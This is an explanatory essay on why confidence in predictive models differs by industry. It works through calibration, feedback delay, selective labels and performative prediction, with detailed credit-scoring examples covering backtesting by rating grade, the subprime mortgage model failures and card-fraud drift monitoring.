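# Why trust in AI predictions varies across industries

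## What has to be true before a prediction can be checked

An AI prediction is a computer model's estimate of something that nobody yet knows, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a machine is about to fail, or whether a patient will become dangerously ill. The model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to a new one, usually producing a score or a probability. Lenders, factories, weather services, hospitals, employers, courts and software companies all use these predictions. Some act on them almost without thinking and others are wary, and trust does not always match the quality of the model. Trust varies partly because industries differ in how easily anyone can find out whether a prediction was right.

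A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained, and repeats this for years. An employer who ranks job applicants by a score learns slowly, and only in part, how good the score was, because the people it hires take months or years to show their ability and the applicants it rejects go to work somewhere else. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, connect such differences in feedback to differences in skill. They cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when meteorologists had put the chance at 90%. People who feel 90% sure of a judgement are typically right about 70% of the time.

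### Trust, reliance and warranted confidence

Trust here means a person's or an institution's willingness to depend on a prediction, whether or not the prediction deserves it. Reliance means acting on the prediction. A physician who accepts a model's diagnosis relies on it, whatever the physician privately thinks of the model. The bibliometric review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for people who depend on a system they trust little or not at all. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes mismatches in both directions, since some people also say they trust a system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either.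 Surveys of attitudes are therefore weak evidence of what an industry does with its models.

Whether people trust a machine or merely rely on it makes little practical difference, because a bad prediction does the same damage either way. Some philosophers object that "trust" is the wrong word for machines because trust requires someone who can have good or ill will, and they may be right.

Trust in a model is warranted when it matches the evidence of how often, and where, the model's predictions prove right. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) propose detecting unwarranted trust by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If trust does not change, it was based on something other than the model's quality, perhaps a polished interface. By this criterion, someone who trusts a good model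 because of its interface has unwarranted trust, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

In this definition, where a model is right matters as much as how often. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, but whose correct answers cluster in certain groups of cases. A loan officer who knows which groups those are can use the model, but knowing its overall accuracy isn't enough.

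They also distinguish between trust based on following a model's reasoning and trust based on its track record. They argue that the second kind amounts to "trust in the evaluation scheme". A track record is persuasive only if the recorded outcomes are correct, the past cases resemble future ones, and the measure of success captures what the user cares about.

### Calibration and discrimination

A track record can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability happen. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank the cases that will have the outcome above those that will not. Suppose a clinic scores 200 patients for the risk of a complication, which then occurs in 10 of the 100 patients in a low-risk group and 30 of the 100 in a high-risk group. Three models score the patients as follows.

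| | Score, low-risk group | Score, high-risk group | Discrimination (AUC) | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10% | 30% | | |
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 0.66 | Good |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 0.66 | Every risk doubled |
| Model C | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | Right only on average |

The AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the complication scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Models A and B rank the patients identically, so they have the same AUC. But if the clinic treats everyone who scores 15% or more, it treats 100 people under model A and all 200 under model B.

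In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give the example of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, both tested on the records of two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771, and its probabilities were accurate. NICE Framingham had a very slightly better AUC of 0.776, but it overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

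Calibration is also more likely than ranking ability to worsen when a model is used in a new setting. A model built in a university hospital, where a disease is common, may overstate risk in a regional hospital where it is rarer, because the model's features seldom account for the whole difference between the two hospitals. Yet researchers tend to report ranking ability and leave out calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, describes calibration as the performance measure that studies of machine-learning models in medicine omit most often.

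### Feedback delay, ground truth and error visibility

Testing either property takes outcomes. Three features of an industry determine whether it has them in usable form.

Feedback delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the outcome. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines it as the outcome's arrival time minus the case's arrival time. The delay can be zero, positive, or infinite if the outcome never arrives. A positive delay can be fixed or vary from case to case, as with card fraud, which may surface only after a dispute.

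A delay in learning outcomes matters most when conditions change. Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in the link between their features and the outcome. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift in a mental-health classifier and set an alarm for when its precision, the share of its positive predictions that prove right, fell more than 5% below the starting level. With immediate outcomes, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With outcomes a month late, it never went off. That result was close to inevitable, because the run lasted only 20 steps and the delay took up 18 of them, but a real monitoring team with a yearly review has the same problem when outcomes take most of the year to arrive.

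When teams can't yet check predictions against outcomes, they often compare this month's inputs with last year's or estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities instead. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the second method assumes the probabilities are well calibrated. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, calibration gets worse and the estimate is typically too high just when the team most needs a warning.

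People judge a prediction against a recorded outcome, called the ground truth. Ground truth may be available for only a small share of predictions, or it may be of poor quality because it records a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Courts, for example, want to know about reoffending but have data on re-arrest. These two problems can occur separately. Even a complete record of arrests omits crimes for which the police arrested nobody.

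Error visibility is whether anyone notices a wrong prediction without a special investigation, and who notices it. Often only one side of the error is visible. Larrick and Feiler describe how shop managers who forecast demand can see from unsold stock exactly how far a forecast was too high, but can see from a sold-out shelf only that it was too low, so over time they come to underestimate demand. In lending, D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a loan that defaults hurts the lender's accounts, while refusing someone who would have repaid hurts mainly the applicant. Visibility affects trust because people quickly lose faith in a system once they see it fail, as Everett and colleagues report, while an error that nobody sees has no such effect.

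Any one of these features can be the only obstacle to checking a prediction. A life insurer that predicts which customers will die within twenty years receives a death certificate for each death, along with a claim its staff can hardly miss, so its only difficulty is the twenty-year wait. A website that predicts which articles readers will click gets the result within seconds, and its engineers can see the errors, but a click is a poor measure of whether the article was worth reading. A health centre that predicts missed appointments has a complete attendance log by the next day. But the receptionist who sees an empty chair has no reason to look up yesterday's score, so a model that has stopped working could stay in use for years until someone compares the scores with the log.

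### What research on human experts adds

Psychologists have studied a similar question about professional judgment. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other practitioners whose intuitions were impressively good. Though they came from opposing schools, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The environment must be regular enough to supply valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

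Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later identified cues the nurses were using that were not yet in the medical literature. A trader picking individual shares lacks a regular environment, because the price already reflects any public information that could help. A regular environment can still involve chance, so even a skilled poker player loses many hands.

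Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether the expert is right. They also warn that skill is "fractionated", so an auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts can get ample feedback on short-term judgements but very little on long-term ones, and the confidence they earn on the short-term work carries over to their long-term judgements.

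Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments from wicked ones by the feedback they provide. Feedback in a kind environment is plentiful, accurate and tied to the judgement that produced it, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's standard example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms were plain. The physician felt each patient's tongue with unwashed hands and predicted the disease, and the predictions were invariably right because the examination itself was spreading typhoid.

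*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they then predict. If the two match, apart from random noise, the environment is kind. The paper gives the example of a manager who selects staff with a test. The manager hires nobody who scores below 10, so has no performance data for low scorers. Those who pass get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. Then the local university lowers its admission standards and the best candidates stop applying, without the manager realising. More data would reduce random noise but not these mismatches. After a thousand more hires above the cut-off, the manager would still not know how applicants below it would perform.

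Much of this also applies to models. No model can predict what the available cues do not determine. A model's accuracy on common cases does not extend to kinds of cases that were rare in its training data, which is another form of fractionated skill. When a model trained at a university hospital is used at a regional one, the learning setting does not match the target setting.

Other parts do not carry over to AI models. People learn from outcomes as they live through them, whereas engineers can train a model in an afternoon on thirty years of old records. A model can therefore become good even when feedback is slow, but slow feedback delays finding out whether it is still good.

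Models can also be useful in environments too irregular for expert intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with those of a formula. The formula was better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the two were level in 65. They attribute the formula's advantage to weak cues that statistics can detect and a formula can apply with perfect consistency. A lender can correctly predict that three in a hundred borrowers will default without knowing which ones. A good formula requires a reliable, measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. Kahneman and Klein also want people to supervise the formula, but they note that people grow less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

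Finally, analysts can backtest a model by running it on old cases and comparing its output with what followed. D'Amour notes that human decisions cannot be tested this way. A loan officer who decided a case with a model's advice, for example, cannot decide it again as if they had never seen the advice.

Where outcomes are missing, organisations often have experts grade the predictions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) defends this practice by citing Kahneman and Klein, and names medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks may meet their conditions for reliable expert judgment. It also cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, but that review, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it, lists intelligence analysts and court judges among the professionals who perform poorly, and physicians among both the good and the poor performers.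 Expert judgment can replace ground truth only on tasks where the expert has had outcomes to learn from, and those tend to be the tasks where a replacement is least needed.

### How long the first verdict takes

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of loans will default, and the true rate is 3%. Losses will be half as large again as the lender planned. How many finished loans does the lender need to see before the error stands out from bad luck? By the usual convention the lender accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (a one-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real error. With p₀ for the predicted rate and p₁ for the true one, the standard approximation is

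n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) ]²

which comes to about 1,400. In concrete terms, the lender expects 28 defaults among 1,400 loans. If the model is right, luck alone pushes the count to 37 or more only about one time in twenty. If the true rate is 3%, the average count is 42, and it reaches 37 about four times in five.

The wait for those outcomes is

T = D + n/r

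where D is the feedback delay, n the number of outcomes needed and r the number of outcomes recorded per month. With a delay of 12 months and 1,400 outcomes a month, the first verdict arrives after 13 months. By then the lender has made 18,200 loans with the model and has results for the first 1,400. A small lender with 100 loans a month waits 26 months, more than half of it for volume and not for the loans to mature. With a one-day delay and 1,400 outcomes a month, the wait is about a month. Note that r counts outcomes, not predictions. An organisation that records what happened in only a quarter of its cases makes the n/r part of the wait four times as long.

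This test needs the least data because it checks only the average. A calibration curve shows whether the 1% predictions and the 10% predictions are each accurate, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise one. At a 2% event rate, getting 200 events requires 10,000 outcomes, which the same large lender would need 19 months to collect.

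The figure of 1,400 also holds only if loan outcomes are independent, but a recession hits many borrowers at once. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is just 0.01, a batch of 1,400 loans gives about as much information about the default rate as 93 independent ones. For banks comparing predicted with actual default rates, several years of outcomes can therefore be far more informative than one year with many loans.

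A short record will often contain no rare failures, so estimating their rate takes different arithmetic. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% gives p of about 3/n. Under this rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, no failures in n trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 3/n. After 1,400 predictions without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 470. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure. The approximation works for samples above about 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers. Zero detected failures also means little where errors are hard to see, and the guide tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers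 looked for harm.

### Decisions that spoil their own evidence

So far the missing outcomes have only been late or few. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from a more serious problem. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to the outcome, an estimate of accuracy is out of date but otherwise sound. If the decision or the outcome affects which results people see, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer does not fix it.

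The most common case is selective labels, where outcomes can be observed only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example because a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. In medicine, the problem was already known as verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a test's accuracy are biased when only selected patients receive the definitive examination.

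D'Amour ran into the problem as a graduate student consulting for a microlending company. If a model is stricter than the loan officers, the company can check it, because the officers approved the loans that the model would refuse and the repayments are on file. If the model is more generous, there are no repayment records for the additional loans it would approve, because the officers refused them.

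Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. A model would have approved 550 of those 600, plus 100 whom the officers rejected. Of the 550, 22 defaulted, but no one knows whether the other 100 would have repaid. If all of them would have, the model's default rate is 22 in 650, or 3.4%. If none would have, it is 122 in 650, or 18.8%. The data cannot narrow that range, and neither could data on another 10,000 applicants handled the same way. It is risky to assume that the 100 resemble approved applicants with similar paperwork, because the officers may also have had reasons they never wrote down.

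A lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some defaults in order to learn how they would have repaid. D'Amour explains a less drastic design by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who randomise whether the human decision-maker sees the AI's advice. Because randomisation gives both groups the same underlying mix of good and bad borrowers, approvals and defaults are enough to show which group of decisions was better. How well the model would do acting alone can still only be estimated as a range, though the trial makes that range narrower.

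The second way to spoil evidence is to change the outcome. If a city forecasts a traffic jam and drivers take another road, the jam does not form. The typhoid physician's predictions had the reverse effect and came true because of the physician. Researchers now call both effects performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data caused by the model's own use. Even with instant, complete and accurate records, a warning that people heed successfully can look the same as a false alarm. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the warning, which means withholding the warning, or the response to it, in some randomly chosen cases. This is easier for a traffic service than for a doctor who believes the warning.

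The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, recounts how other scholars replied in the 1950s that if outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, some forecast will match the outcome it causes. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 80% when nobody forecasts one, and falls by six points for every ten points of forecast probability because drivers divert. With a forecast of 80%, a jam happens only 32% of the time, but with a forecast of 50%, it happens 50% of the time, so that forecast is perfectly calibrated.

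Predictions calibrated in this sense can still do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated predictions can always be found efficiently, even when predictions shape outcomes, but cautions that they are not always desirable. If a school withdraws tutoring from pupils whom a model marks as likely to fail, those pupils may fail at the predicted rate partly because they lost the tutoring.

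## Credit scoring: slow outcomes, long records

Lenders were using statistical scores long before people called such models AI. They keep careful records because every loan that goes bad costs them money, but they find out late how each loan turns out. Whether decades of records make up for that delay depends on how closely the old loans resemble the new ones.

### From a score to a probability of default

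The FICO score, the best-known credit score in the United States, summarizes a person's history of debts and repayments as a number that is nearly always between 500 and 800. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) explain in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that it ranks borrowers by their chance of a negative credit event in the next two years, from one missed payment to bankruptcy. The score is not based on income or assets.

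A bank needs a borrower's probability of default (PD) to price a loan or set capital aside for it. Default usually means that the borrower has fallen 90 days behind, or that the bank thinks full repayment unlikely. Many banks use logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the borrower and treats the total as the logarithm of the odds of repayment. They then rescale this total into a score. In one common design, a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1, and every extra 20 points double the odds. The PD is then 1 in 31, or 3.2%, at a score of 600, 1.6% at 620, and 0.8% at 640.

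Banks often sort borrowers into rating grades and give each grade a single probability of default (PD), which they set to match its average default rate over many years. In a grade with a PD of 2%, 1% of borrowers may default in a good year and 4% in a recession, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

### Why the outcome is usually fixed at twelve months

A borrower can default at any point in a loan, even in the twentieth year of a mortgage, so the lender has to choose a period over which to predict default. The Basel standards, the international rules on bank capital, use one year, which fits banks' annual accounts and covers each season once. A much shorter period would miss most defaults, because a loan doesn't count as in default until the borrower is 90 days behind. A longer one would catch more, but the bank would wait longer to check its predictions and would train its models on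 older loans.

A loan's good first year is weak evidence of how it will perform in its fifth. Rajan and colleagues cite a 1993 study of FICO scores taken when mortgages began, which found that the scores' ability to predict default fell by about 25% when the window was extended to three to five years.

In a typical yearly check, the bank lists the borrowers in a grade who are not in default on 1 January and counts how many default by 31 December. The check includes old loans as well as new ones, which is how the bank builds up a long record. But the bank must still wait a year for the first test of the probability of default (PD) it assigned in January.

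### Backtesting by rating grade

Suppose a bank has 2,000 borrowers in three grades, and its model predicts 58 defaults in total. By the end of the year, 58 borrowers have defaulted.

| Grade | Borrowers | PD | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Most the test allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| B | 700 | 3% | 21 | 14 | 28 |
| C | 300 | 9% | 27 | 37 | 35 |
| All | 2,000 | 2.9% | 58 | 58 | 70 |

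The total is exactly right, but the bank overestimated the risk of its safer borrowers and underestimated the risk of its riskiest ones, so it is probably charging grade C borrowers too little. This is why banks and their supervisors test each grade separately.

The last column comes from the binomial test, the standard tool for the job. It assumes that the PD is right and that borrowers default independently of one another, and then asks how high the default rate could go through bad luck alone. With n borrowers, and a 5% risk of rejecting a good model, the limit is approximately

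p* = PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) ÷ n)

For grade C this gives 11.7%, or 35 defaults, and the grade had 37.

The limit moves closer to the PD as the number of borrowers grows, so in a very large grade models fail the test for trivial errors. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grade with a PD of 0.83% and a default rate of 0.92%, which passes with 3,000 borrowers and fails with 50,000.

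### Why correlated defaults make the test reject too often

Borrowers do not default independently, because they share an economy. Casellina and colleagues, who wrote their staff paper for the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union's bank regulator, use a standard model of this. It gives each borrower a level of creditworthiness

z = √ρ × y + √(1 − ρ) × u

where y is the state of the economy, the same for everyone, and u is the borrower's private luck. The borrower defaults if z falls below a fixed threshold. The asset correlation ρ sets how much the economy matters.

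If a grade's probability of default (PD) of 5% is exactly right as a long-run average and the asset correlation ρ is 5%, then 7.2% of borrowers default in a year when the economy is one standard deviation worse than normal. About one year in six is at least that bad. With 10,000 borrowers, the plain binomial test rejects the model when the default rate exceeds about 5.4%. In the EBA paper's simulations, the test rejected this correct model 36.8% of the time with 10,000 borrowers and 21.9% of the time with 500, when it should have done so 5% of the time. More borrowers make the problem worse because differences in individual luck average out, but the economy's effect on all borrowers does not.

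The remedy is a higher limit on defaults. For 200 borrowers with a PD of 5%, the plain test allows 15 defaults, and a test that assumes an asset correlation of 5% allows 20. Bad years also tend to follow bad years. If the economic factor has a serial correlation of 80% from one year to the next, the limit rises to 27 defaults, or 13.5% of borrowers.

Raising the limit also makes a bad model less likely to fail the test. Suppose a bank estimates a 5% probability of default for a very large grade whose true long-run default rate is 7.5%. With an asset correlation of 5%, the corrected limit for a single year is about 9.5%. The grade's default rate would exceed that limit in fewer than one year in four, so the bank would need more years of outcomes to detect the error reliably.

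### What European banks' records show

Casellina and colleagues ran these tests on loans to small and medium-sized companies by 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024, which gave them 2,250 yearly results for individual grades. On average, the banks' PDs were 1.5 times the default rates that followed, and this average stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 every year. But at the low end of the range across banks, PDs were only about half the observed default rates.

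In a test that ignored correlation, grades holding 16.7% of the money lent looked miscalibrated because their defaults ran too far above the predicted probability of default (PD). When the researchers allowed for correlation, the share fell to between 2.9% and 3.5%. They took the correlations from earlier studies because eight years of data are too few to measure them. In their own data, the serial correlation may be nearer 40%, which with an asset correlation of 5% would raise the share to 5.5%.

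Another test, based on the second-worst of the eight years, flagged 16.1% of lending. It allows for asset correlation but not for bad years coming in runs, which raises its false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%. So the figure of about 3% depends on an assumption about the economy that nobody can yet check with these data.

Other results depend less on that assumption. Raising the PDs of every failing grade would lower the banks' combined Tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) by 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points from 15.7%. Among banks that failed the plain test in at least five of the eight years, almost 85% failed again in 2024. Repeated failure is harder to attribute to a bad year than a single failure, which can be nearly accidental. For example, one grade with 9,493 borrowers and about €29 billion of lending failed in 2023 with a PD of 1.54%, and would have passed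 with 1.58%.

### Portfolios with almost no defaults

In a quarter of the yearly results in the EBA paper, two or fewer borrowers defaulted. Loans to governments, large banks and the strongest companies can go years without a single default, which leaves almost no defaults to count in a backtest.

Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche, then at Germany's central bank, proposed a way to set cautious PDs in this situation. Their method uses the highest default rate that the record does not rule out, and assumes that the bank has at least ranked its grades correctly. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers in its top grade, 500 in the middle and 300 at the bottom, and none defaults in a year. The only evidence about the bottom grade is its own 300 borrowers, so by the rule of three its PD could be as high as 1.0% at 95% confidence. The top grade can be no riskier than the other two, so all 1,000 borrowers count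 as evidence about it, and its PD could be as high as 0.30%.

The bank's own model may estimate a default rate of 0.03% for the top grade, but the record is too short to test this. At that rate the bank would expect three defaults in 10,000 borrower-years, which 200 top-grade borrowers would take 50 years to accumulate. The cautious upper limit also depends on the chosen confidence level, which the data do not settle. Lowering it from 95% to 50% cuts the top grade's limit from 0.30% to 0.07%. Allowing for correlation between defaults raises the limits again, since a run of good years can hide a much higher average default rate.

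### How the subprime models failed

Even a long record with many defaults can be misleading. The best-documented case is the American market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit histories).

Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice called securitisation, rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Rajan and colleagues argue that this changed how carefully lenders chose their borrowers. A lender that keeps a mortgage has good reason to find out things that no form records, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether the appraiser inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information. An investor who buys thousands of loans can check only hard information, such as the FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and pays a price based on that. A lender that expects to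 sell the loan therefore bears the cost of collecting soft information and gets nothing for it.

In 1997, FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had largely stopped using other information.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within 24 months. Its predictions were too low for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%, an error of 7.8 percentage points. For 2006 loans, the error was 25.5 points.

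The record showed no sign of the problem because it had been accurate for its own time. When the researchers fitted a model to the earliest loans with little paperwork and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero. But those old loans had gone only to people who had passed a check that was not recorded in the data. In 1998 a borrower with a score of 620 had often satisfied a loan officer as well. By 2006 lenders frequently relied on the score alone. Average FICO scores among borrowers even rose, from 611 to 636. More loans from the 1990s would have made the model's estimates more precise but no more accurate for 2006.

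The delay made things worse, because loans made at the end of 2004 did not complete their 24 months until the end of 2006, after lenders had made the even worse loans of 2005 and 2006. Refitting the model every year reduced the error for 2006 loans only partly, from 25.5 points to 15.1. Even that improvement overstates what a lender could have achieved, because the refitted model used the 24-month results of 2005 loans, which nobody had until 2007.

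Falling house prices do not fully explain the errors. The national index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, too late to explain the errors for 2004 loans. When Rajan and colleagues gave the yearly refitted model the house prices that actually followed, which no forecaster could have known, about half of the error remained. Their evidence on soft information is indirect, because they could not observe it and had no figures on how many loans each lender sold. But the errors were largest where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low scores and small deposits, and from 2003 onwards among those with little paperwork.

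They see this as an example of the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical relationship can break down when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy. Investors and rating agencies had priced the loans with hard-information models, which gave lenders a reason to neglect everything the models left out.

### The applicants nobody lent to

The subprime records covered only approved loans. All lending records have this problem, known as selective labels, and lenders use "reject inference" to estimate the missing outcomes. One method assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid like approved borrowers with similar records, but loan officers may have refused them for reasons that were not recorded. Another uses credit bureau files to see how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This provides actual repayment data, but only for applicants whom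 another lender approved.

Lending to a small random sample of the applicants a lender would refuse avoids both weaknesses, but it can lose money. Suppose a lender earns €200 on each loan that is repaid and loses €1,200 on each default. It breaks even when one loan in seven (14.3%) defaults. It lends to 300 applicants picked at random from those it would have refused. If 75 default, the lender has lost €45,000 and learned that the true default rate for this group is probably between 20% and 30%, so it was right to refuse them. If 36 default, the true rate is probably between 8% and 16%. The lender has made a small profit, but it still doesn't know whether lending to the whole group would be profitable. Telling a rate of 12% from the break-even rate would take about 1,400 loans.

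The sample of rejected applicants has to be random, because if loan officers choose the most promising ones, it again reflects their judgement. Some people in the sample will take on debt they cannot repay and carry the default on their credit files, a harm that does not appear in the lender's accounts.

### Card fraud, and monitoring without outcomes

Banks learn outcomes sooner for card fraud than for loans. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud, while cardholders dispute payments and investigators settle the disputes, and at 12 to 36 months for loans. Fraud outcome data also goes out of date faster, because fraudsters study which payments get through and change their methods, often making their payments look as ordinary as possible. Borrowers don't adapt like this on the same scale.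 Fraud teams face selective labels too, since a payment that the bank blocks never produces a dispute.

While they wait, both teams watch the model's inputs and scores for signs of change. A common measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides the scores into bands, compares each band's share of cases now with its share when the bank built the model, and adds up

(share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

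over all the bands. If half of applicants scored below 600 when the model was new and only a quarter do today, the index is 0.27. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as a significant shift.

Solozobov tested what such measures can detect, using 1.37 million loans that the online lender Lending Club made from 2008 to 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and then damaged the later data. Adding random noise to borrowers' incomes and other inputs raised the stability index for the inputs by as much as 1.84. None of the measures changed when he left the inputs alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans.

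The second result was certain in advance, because the measures use only inputs and scores and cannot detect a change that affects neither. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, also by Solozobov, reports an earlier simulation with the same split in 590,540 online payments. The measures responded in all five monitoring periods when the inputs shifted, but in none when he relabelled fraudulent payments as legitimate, even though the recorded fraud rate ended at 0.2%, against 3.4% in the untouched data.

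The successes are weaker than they sound because Solozobov could compare each damaged data set with an undamaged copy, which no bank has. Even in the undamaged Lending Club data, all four of his measures already exceeded their alarm levels every year from 2012 onwards, because borrowers had changed so much since 2008. An analyst watching only the alarms would therefore have seen no difference when Solozobov added the noise.

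Subprime lending had both kinds of change. The share of loans with little or no paperwork rose from about 25% to 45%, which a monitoring team could have seen at once. The relationship between a borrower's score and their risk also changed, and no measure of the inputs could have shown by how much. Solozobov recommends that organisations regularly check a sample of cases against true outcomes. Lenders can also look at early signs such as missed first payments, but to forecast defaults from these, they have to assume that early trouble leads to default as often as it used to.

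### How supervision turns records into confidence

Outsiders trust a lender's own records only if someone else can check them. Under EU law, banks that use their own models to calculate capital must validate those models regularly. Since 2021 they have also reported the number of borrowers, the PD and the observed default rate for each grade on a common scale, and these reports made the EBA paper possible. A bank that predicts too few defaults can expect its supervisor to ask it to hold more capital.

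This pressure mostly pushes estimates up, which may be one reason why PDs run at 1.5 times the observed default rates. Regulatory PDs are long-run averages with deliberate safety margins, so outsiders have more reason to believe that most banks do not understate defaults than that any given PD is accurate. Casellina and colleagues warn that excessive caution can hurt banks' profits and their ability to lend. They also note that banks and supervisors publish few backtest results, and propose a public dashboard.

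In the United States, supervisors loosened their approach in 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that on April 17 the three federal bank regulators had replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The new guidance still covers "outcomes analyses", the comparison of predictions with results, but the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, so American banks' main reason to backtest is now to limit their own losses.

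The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators called these two technologies novel and rapidly evolving. *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework the OCC issued for its examiners on November 4, covers both. According to a footnote, the title refers to what US law had called artificial intelligence, along with its future promise, following a presidential executive order. Ordinary credit-scoring models stay under the April principles.

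The OCC's framework applies to credit decisions, among other uses. The OCC suggests that banks match their controls to the consequences of a failure and to how much a system can do without human approval. A simple program that can move money may therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

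Examiners will find language models hard to judge by the methods that work for credit scores. If a bank uses a language model to help decide on loans and replaces it with a newer version after six months, none of the old version's loans will have reached twelve months. The bank can test the new version on old applications instead, but recent training text may include reports of which companies went bankrupt, and the test would then overstate how well the model forecasts for those companies.

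## Industrial process control: errors seen within minutes

Refineries, factories and cooling plants get some of the fastest feedback of any industry that depends on predictions, but only on what their sensors measure. A chemical plant that forecasts a reactor's temperature five minutes ahead can check the forecast against a thermometer five minutes later, 288 times a day, whereas a bank waits a year to learn which borrowers defaulted.

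### How a control loop works

A home thermostat is a simple control loop. A sensor measures the temperature, the thermostat compares it with a target (the setpoint) and turns the heating on or off, and the next measurement shows the effect. Most industrial loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which moves a valve according to how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. A PID controller has no model of the plant, so it can respond only to errors that have already appeared.

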